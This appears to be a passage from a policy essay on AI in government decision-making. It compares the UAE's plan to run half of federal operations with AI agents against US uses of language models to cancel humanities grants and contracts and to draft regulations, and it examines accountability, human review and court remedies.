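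The best defense of thresholds is that they are explicit. A caseworker who flags suspicious claims by instinct also has a threshold, but nobody can read it, and she may apply a stricter one to some groups than to others. Kentucky's counties differed widely in how often judges released people without money bail, and no voter had chosen those differences. An agency could publish a table like the one above and let an elected council choose a column. The table wouldn't have to reveal which factors the model uses, so fraudsters would learn little from it.

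The openness is only potential, though, because a threshold in a confidential vendor contract is as hidden as a caseworker's instincts, and it applies to far more people. Disclosure rules such as those of Italy's Council of State can help, but the public would learn almost nothing from the number 70 without the error rates on either side of it.

Those error rates may be hard to get. The agency knows how many flagged claims turned out to be fraudulent, but nobody has checked the others. With the lower threshold, 8,860 claims go uninvestigated, and 40 of them are fraudulent. If the agency checked 500 of these at random, it would expect to find about two frauds, but could easily find none or five by chance. In practice, the example's figure of 200 frauds would be a rough estimate, and the people who built the model would be best placed to make it. A council that wanted to choose the threshold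 for itself would first have to pay for a much larger random check, which would mean investigating many honest people whom the model had not flagged.

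## AI-run services and rule-writing in the United Arab Emirates and the United States

The fear of a technical elite is easier to judge against what governments have done. Since early 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has planned to run public services and draft laws with AI. In the United States, officials have used language models to choose which grants and contracts to cancel and to work on regulations. For each programme, we can ask who set the goal, who could read and reject the AI's output, whether anyone gave reasons, and whether a court or legislature could undo the result.

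### The Emirati plan for half of government

In April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. An AI agent carries out a series of steps towards a goal. For example, it might check documents, update a record and issue a permit. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the aim was "autonomous execution and decision-making", and the prime minister spoke of systems that act "without human intervention".

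The country's president set this goal, not engineers. The government said it would assess ministers and agency heads on how quickly they carried out his order. A month later, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, the Cabinet told each ministry to form a team, headed by its minister, to convert services and set its own targets and indicators. An official who thinks a service is unsuitable for an agent therefore has to persuade a minister whose appraisal depends on converting services.

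By November the official wording had softened. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, gives the target as "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations. That could include a tool that looks up information for a call-centre worker. Mohamed Roushdy, a technology executive quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, thinks 50% is achievable under a definition like that, but expects problems of trust and accountability to hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Reaching 50% wouldn't show whether staff still made nearly every decision or agents made most of them.

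Much of the plan was still ahead in early December 2026:

| Part of the plan | Position |
|---|---|
| Agents for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support | Launched in May 2026 |
| "Control tower" that logs what agents do | In place, according to the AI minister in October |
| AI training for 80,000 federal employees | About half done by October, due to finish in August 2027 |
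| FedAI, a shared platform for building and running agents | Cabinet approved its launch on 25 November |
| Mira, an assistant through which people will use government services | Due in March 2027 |
| AI system for drafting laws | In development, due in 2027 |

The UAE's first AI agents mostly help staff. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes one that supports purchasing teams, one that helps verify and review tax data, and one that finds information for customer-service workers. They sound more like other countries' advisory tools than a government that runs itself. But if the tax agent also influences whom the authority audits, it could create the kind of repeated, unnoticed burden that Dutch regulators found in their tax authority's selection tools.

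Gokulan (2026) reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that 17 private Emirati and foreign technology companies joined FedAI as partners in late November. Their models and platforms will affect what the agents can do, but the government still chooses which services to give the agents.

### A red line at people's livelihoods

Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, explained in October how the government had chosen the 50% figure. Officials had mapped all government services and decided that about 70% were suitable for some use of AI. They judged the risk of a mistake too high for the other 30%. If services are counted the same way in both percentages, ministries have to convert about five of every seven suitable services, which leaves them few alternatives if some later prove unsuitable.

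Al Olama also barred agents from making any decision that could affect a person's livelihood, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026), which gives passport renewal as an example of a task they may do. But this limit is hard to apply. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) lists work permits among the services that Mira will handle first, and a foreign worker who is refused a permit may lose both a job and the right to stay.

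The two statements are compatible if the agent only gathers the documents, or if it can approve a permit but must pass any refusal to an employee. The second arrangement is attractive because most applicants get an immediate answer and the employee has time for those who might lose their permits. If 10,000 people apply to renew permits in a month and the agent approves 9,600, an employee examines the other 400. She would still be vulnerable to anchoring if the agent had marked all 400 "refuse".

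Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026) reports that, under a government guide from August, an agent should get the user's approval before it acts, hand unusual cases to an employee, and let people object or make corrections. The employee receives the details of the request and the steps completed so far, so the applicant doesn't have to explain everything again. But the employee then starts from the agent's version of the case. If the agent misread a salary certificate, she may not find out unless she opens the certificate.

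The control tower should help with mistakes that recur across many cases. According to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, every agent must connect to it, and it logs each action and "thought" for other agents and people to audit. An auditor could find, for example, that agents keep misreading certificates from one bank. An applicant would need access to the log of their own case to use it in an appeal, but Al Olama described the tower only as a tool for government oversight.

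It is also unclear who has promised to take responsibility when an agent does harm. Gulf News quotes Al Olama as saying that the institution deploying the agent is responsible, but WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) attributes nearly the same words to another panel member, Gabon's digital minister. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, has since made a similar commitment in general terms. Using the example of an agent that processes and issues a trade licence, she said the applicant must be able to find out who is responsible and challenge a wrong or biased decision.

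The checks on the programme are mostly inside the government that ordered it. In June the prime minister approved a new AI and data authority, which sets standards, checks that federal bodies comply, and reports to the Cabinet. According to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*, Al Olama chairs the authority, and the country has no general AI law like the EU's. People can challenge administrative decisions in the courts, but the Federal National Council can't block a programme the rulers want. The Council is mainly advisory, and the rulers appoint half its members.

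Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, call the plan reckless. They argue that an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, that nobody may be able to trace a decision through a long chain of automated steps, and that citizens will have to prove the system wrong. They point to Arkansas and Idaho, where algorithms replaced nurses in assessing home care and some severely disabled people lost 20–50% of their care hours. Courts stopped both systems, but only after people had gone without care.

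Their warning about scale seems right, and the red line partly answers it. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that human review comes too late once designers have fixed a system's goals, and recommends deciding in advance where the system may act alone. Excluding 30% of services is such a decision, but officials made it themselves, and outsiders would need to see the list to judge whether they drew the line in the right place.

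### Drafting laws with AI in the Emirates

The lawmaking plan dates from a year earlier, in April 2025, when the UAE Cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build a system that links federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system would track the effects of laws, regularly suggest changes and make the legislative process up to 70% faster.

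WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes a framework in which AI is meant to assist legislators while humans decide "at every critical point". The Cabinet's secretariat developed it with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC. In November, Al Hammadi said that specialists would review the system's drafts and that the government hoped to make the system available in 2027, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). So AI is not yet writing Emirati law, at least in this system, despite widespread reports that it already does.

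Reviewing drafts does not cover the earlier decision about which problems deserve a law. Suppose the system receives daily data on how long companies wait for licences, but domestic workers' complaints about unpaid wages rarely reach a database. It might propose five good amendments on licensing and none on wages. Lawyers could check every clause of the five drafts without noticing that wages were missing. In a country with an independent parliament, a member could raise the wages problem anyway. The Emirati plan relies more on the Cabinet to look for problems outside its own data.

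### How two officials cancelled humanities grants

The best-documented American case began with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit that President Trump created in January 2025 to cut federal spending. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Scholars and writers sued, and the evidence they obtained shows how it happened:

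1. Trump issued orders to end programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and to reduce spending.
2. Two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took control of choosing the grants. Neither had worked in the humanities, grant administration or government before.
3. Fox gave ChatGPT hundreds of grant descriptions and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and include a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters.
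4. The pair selected grants they considered related to DEI, along with others they thought added to the national debt.
5. Termination letters went out with the signature of the endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. DOGE had put it there, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

Fox's prompt set both a target and a threshold. The target was "DEI", which he didn't define, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. The words "at all" set the threshold about as low as possible. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to offer an "inclusive" experience, and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) gives these and other examples.

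On paper, McDonald made the final decision as head of the agency. Although he could read the results, he couldn't stop them. DOGE overruled him on an anthology of stories by Soviet Jewish writers that he testified was neither related to DEI nor wasteful, according to International Business Times UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE had pressed McDonald to "move faster" because the White House wanted speed.

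Closer attention by DOGE staff might not have helped much. One of them defended cancelling a film about the slave labour of Jewish women during the Holocaust on the grounds that it focused on Jewish culture and women's voices. He agreed with the software's reasoning rather than overlooking an obvious error, so a requirement for a human to review each result would still have let him approve the cancellation.

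### What the court could undo

In May 2026 the federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the grant cancellations violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that Congress had given DOGE no authority to make them. Her declaration, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Federal judge ruled DOGE grant cuts violated First and Fifth Amendments*, was that DOGE lacked authority even "to identify, select, or direct" the terminations. The ruling therefore covers the selection of grants as well as the final act, and an agency head's signature didn't make that selection lawful.

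The government's lawyers argued that the cuts lawfully carried out the president's priorities. They also tried to distance the officials from the software, arguing in a filing quoted by SDNY Blog that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out context and "inform DEI rationale". McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's line, "The devil made me do it", and called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". She held that using AI did not excuse conduct that would otherwise be unconstitutional, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026).

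This is useful protection against blaming the machine, but it came 13 months after the letters. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately. In July, Veltman (2026) reported in *NEH announces $41M in new grants* that nobody knew when the funds would arrive. A court ruling that the cancellation is void can't by itself restore a small organisation that has dismissed its staff and abandoned an exhibition.

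The case only partly fits the theory of a technical elite. Two unelected people chose the criterion, using a tool they didn't understand well, and gave no proper legal reasons. But their power to overrule the head of an agency came from the White House, not from their access to ChatGPT.

### Contracts and regulations

At the Department of Veterans Affairs, DOGE engineer Sahil Lavingia built a tool that used a language model to label contracts "munchable" if the department could supposedly do without them. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) reports that the tool read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and sometimes invented the contract's value. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia said that nobody should simply run his code and follow its output, and the department said its staff reviewed the results. The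 reporters could confirm about two dozen cancellations from the list, which suggests that review stopped or at least delayed many of the proposed cuts.

The Washington Post's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* (2025) describes a larger DOGE plan for regulations. A July 2025 presentation proposed using AI to examine about 200,000 rules and identify those the law no longer required, with the aim of removing half. The housing department had already used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. An employee there said the tool had misread the law several times. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

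If five lawyers had ten working days to check those 1,083 sections, each would have to review about 22 a day, or one every 22 minutes, including the time to look up the statute behind it. That might be enough time to check a section on an obsolete reporting form, but not one on evictions.

Repealing a regulation is usually slower than cancelling a grant. An agency normally has to publish the proposal, invite comments and explain its final decision, which gives outsiders a chance to catch a misreading before the repeal takes effect, provided officials don't skip these steps to save time. Courts can reject a decision that is unlawful or badly reasoned, and Congress can pass a law to restore what an agency has removed, though the president may veto it. The head of the federal personnel office told Reuters in November 2025 that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body, but agencies can keep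 using tools it left behind.

The Department of Transportation has gone further by using AI to draft rules. ProPublica's *Government by AI?* (2026) describes a plan to have Google's Gemini do most of the drafting, so that a rule could go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. The department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that they didn't need a perfect rule, or even a very good one, and that "good enough" would do. A political appointee, rather than a programmer, had decided how much quality to give up for speed. Staff could still edit the drafts, but several were alarmed that AI would draft rules that keep aircraft and pipelines safe.

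### AI in the search for student visas to revoke

The use of AI against foreign students is harder to reconstruct. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to help review the social-media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. Officials called the programme "Catch and Revoke". Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, set the policy, and the law gives him wide power to revoke visas.

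A student would find it hard to learn what part AI had played. If software flagged a post because it contained the word "intifada", an official might see the post without the lecture announcement it answered. The student might receive only a notice that the department had revoked the visa. American law also bars courts from reviewing most visa revocations directly, except when the revocation is the sole ground for deporting someone. The person affected therefore has less chance than in the case of the humanities grants to see the reasons or get a judge to examine them.

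Courts could still examine the wider policy. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. The case was about whom officials targeted and why, and did not depend on whether software had helped find them. In spring 2025, immigration officials had ended thousands of students' status records after matching names against a criminal database, then restored them after many lawsuits. This ordinary data matching shows that officials could do large-scale harm without a language model.

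### When the model also writes the reasons

An official given only a risk score has to work out the justification, but a language model can write both a recommendation and a page of reasons in seconds. A written explanation is therefore no longer much evidence that the official thought about the case.

An official deciding whether to renew a museum's grant would probably ask what a score of 30 out of 100 meant. A written paragraph might instead explain that attendance fell by 12%, costs rose, and two similar museums are nearby. She can check those three facts more easily than a score that combines hundreds of factors. But if the paragraph leaves out that the museum closed for two months to repair its roof, it is misleading even though every sentence is true, and she will notice only if she looks for missing information.

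Adopting an argument can also change how she judges later cases. Before reading the paragraph, she might have seen the grant as support for local history. Afterwards she may treat attendance as the main question and judge the next museum the same way. The weight-of-advice formula only compares numbers, so it wouldn't measure this change.

Ascher points out that the crude reasons in the humanities case made the discrimination easier to prove. Fox's question and ChatGPT's answers survived, and in some of the answers the stated objection to a project was its focus on Black or Jewish people. A more careful official could have asked for reasons that avoided race and religion. The termination letters might then have seemed lawful, and the grant-holders would have had much less evidence to show a judge. Courts and auditors therefore need the prompts and discarded drafts as well as the final letter.

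A model could draft a regulation, its justification and the replies to public comments. If 4,000 people commented on a railway rule, one engineer might point out that a required brake test damages older wagons. If the model filed her comment under "objections to cost" with 300 others, it could write a polite and accurate reply about cost, and nobody with the power to change the rule would read about the brakes.

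Recording a provisional decision before seeing the advice could help here too, especially if the official also writes down the main reason. Another safeguard is to ask the model for the strongest case on each side. The museum official would then have to choose between two arguments, and the second might well include the roof. Neither safeguard would have restrained Fox and Cavanaugh, who already wanted to cancel grants.

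### The case for moving fast

Supporters of these programmes can point out that slow government also hurts people. A worker who waits six weeks for a permit may lose the job, and an outdated safety rule stays in force for years while officials draft its replacement. The Emirati guide would move the work of finding forms and chasing departments from the applicant to the government. Robodebt did the opposite, moving work from officials to welfare recipients. If AI agents handle routine renewals quickly and correctly, most people will be better off, even if they never speak to anyone.

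The UAE has published ambitious targets, such as halving the time government operations take and improving the accuracy of outputs by 90%. The accuracy target means little without a starting point. If 10% of outputs are wrong now, cutting errors by 90% would leave 1% wrong, but accuracy that is already 90% can't rise by another 90%. It is too early to know whether Mira works, since the public can't use it until March.

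The political argument is that unelected caseworkers and career lawyers shouldn't be able to obstruct goals set by elected or otherwise recognised leaders. This argument has some force. McMahon accepted that a new administration may pursue its own funding priorities. In both countries the orders came from the top, so the public knows whom to hold responsible for the overall direction, even if it can't identify who chose a particular prompt.

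The two countries differ in how the public can act on that knowledge. Emirati ministers answer to the rulers, who will judge them partly on speed. American voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but they first have to learn what happened, and in the humanities case that took a lawsuit and sworn testimony. An openly political decision is easier to contest. For example, the administration's 2027 budget proposes to abolish the humanities endowment, and Congress can debate that proposal and vote it down.
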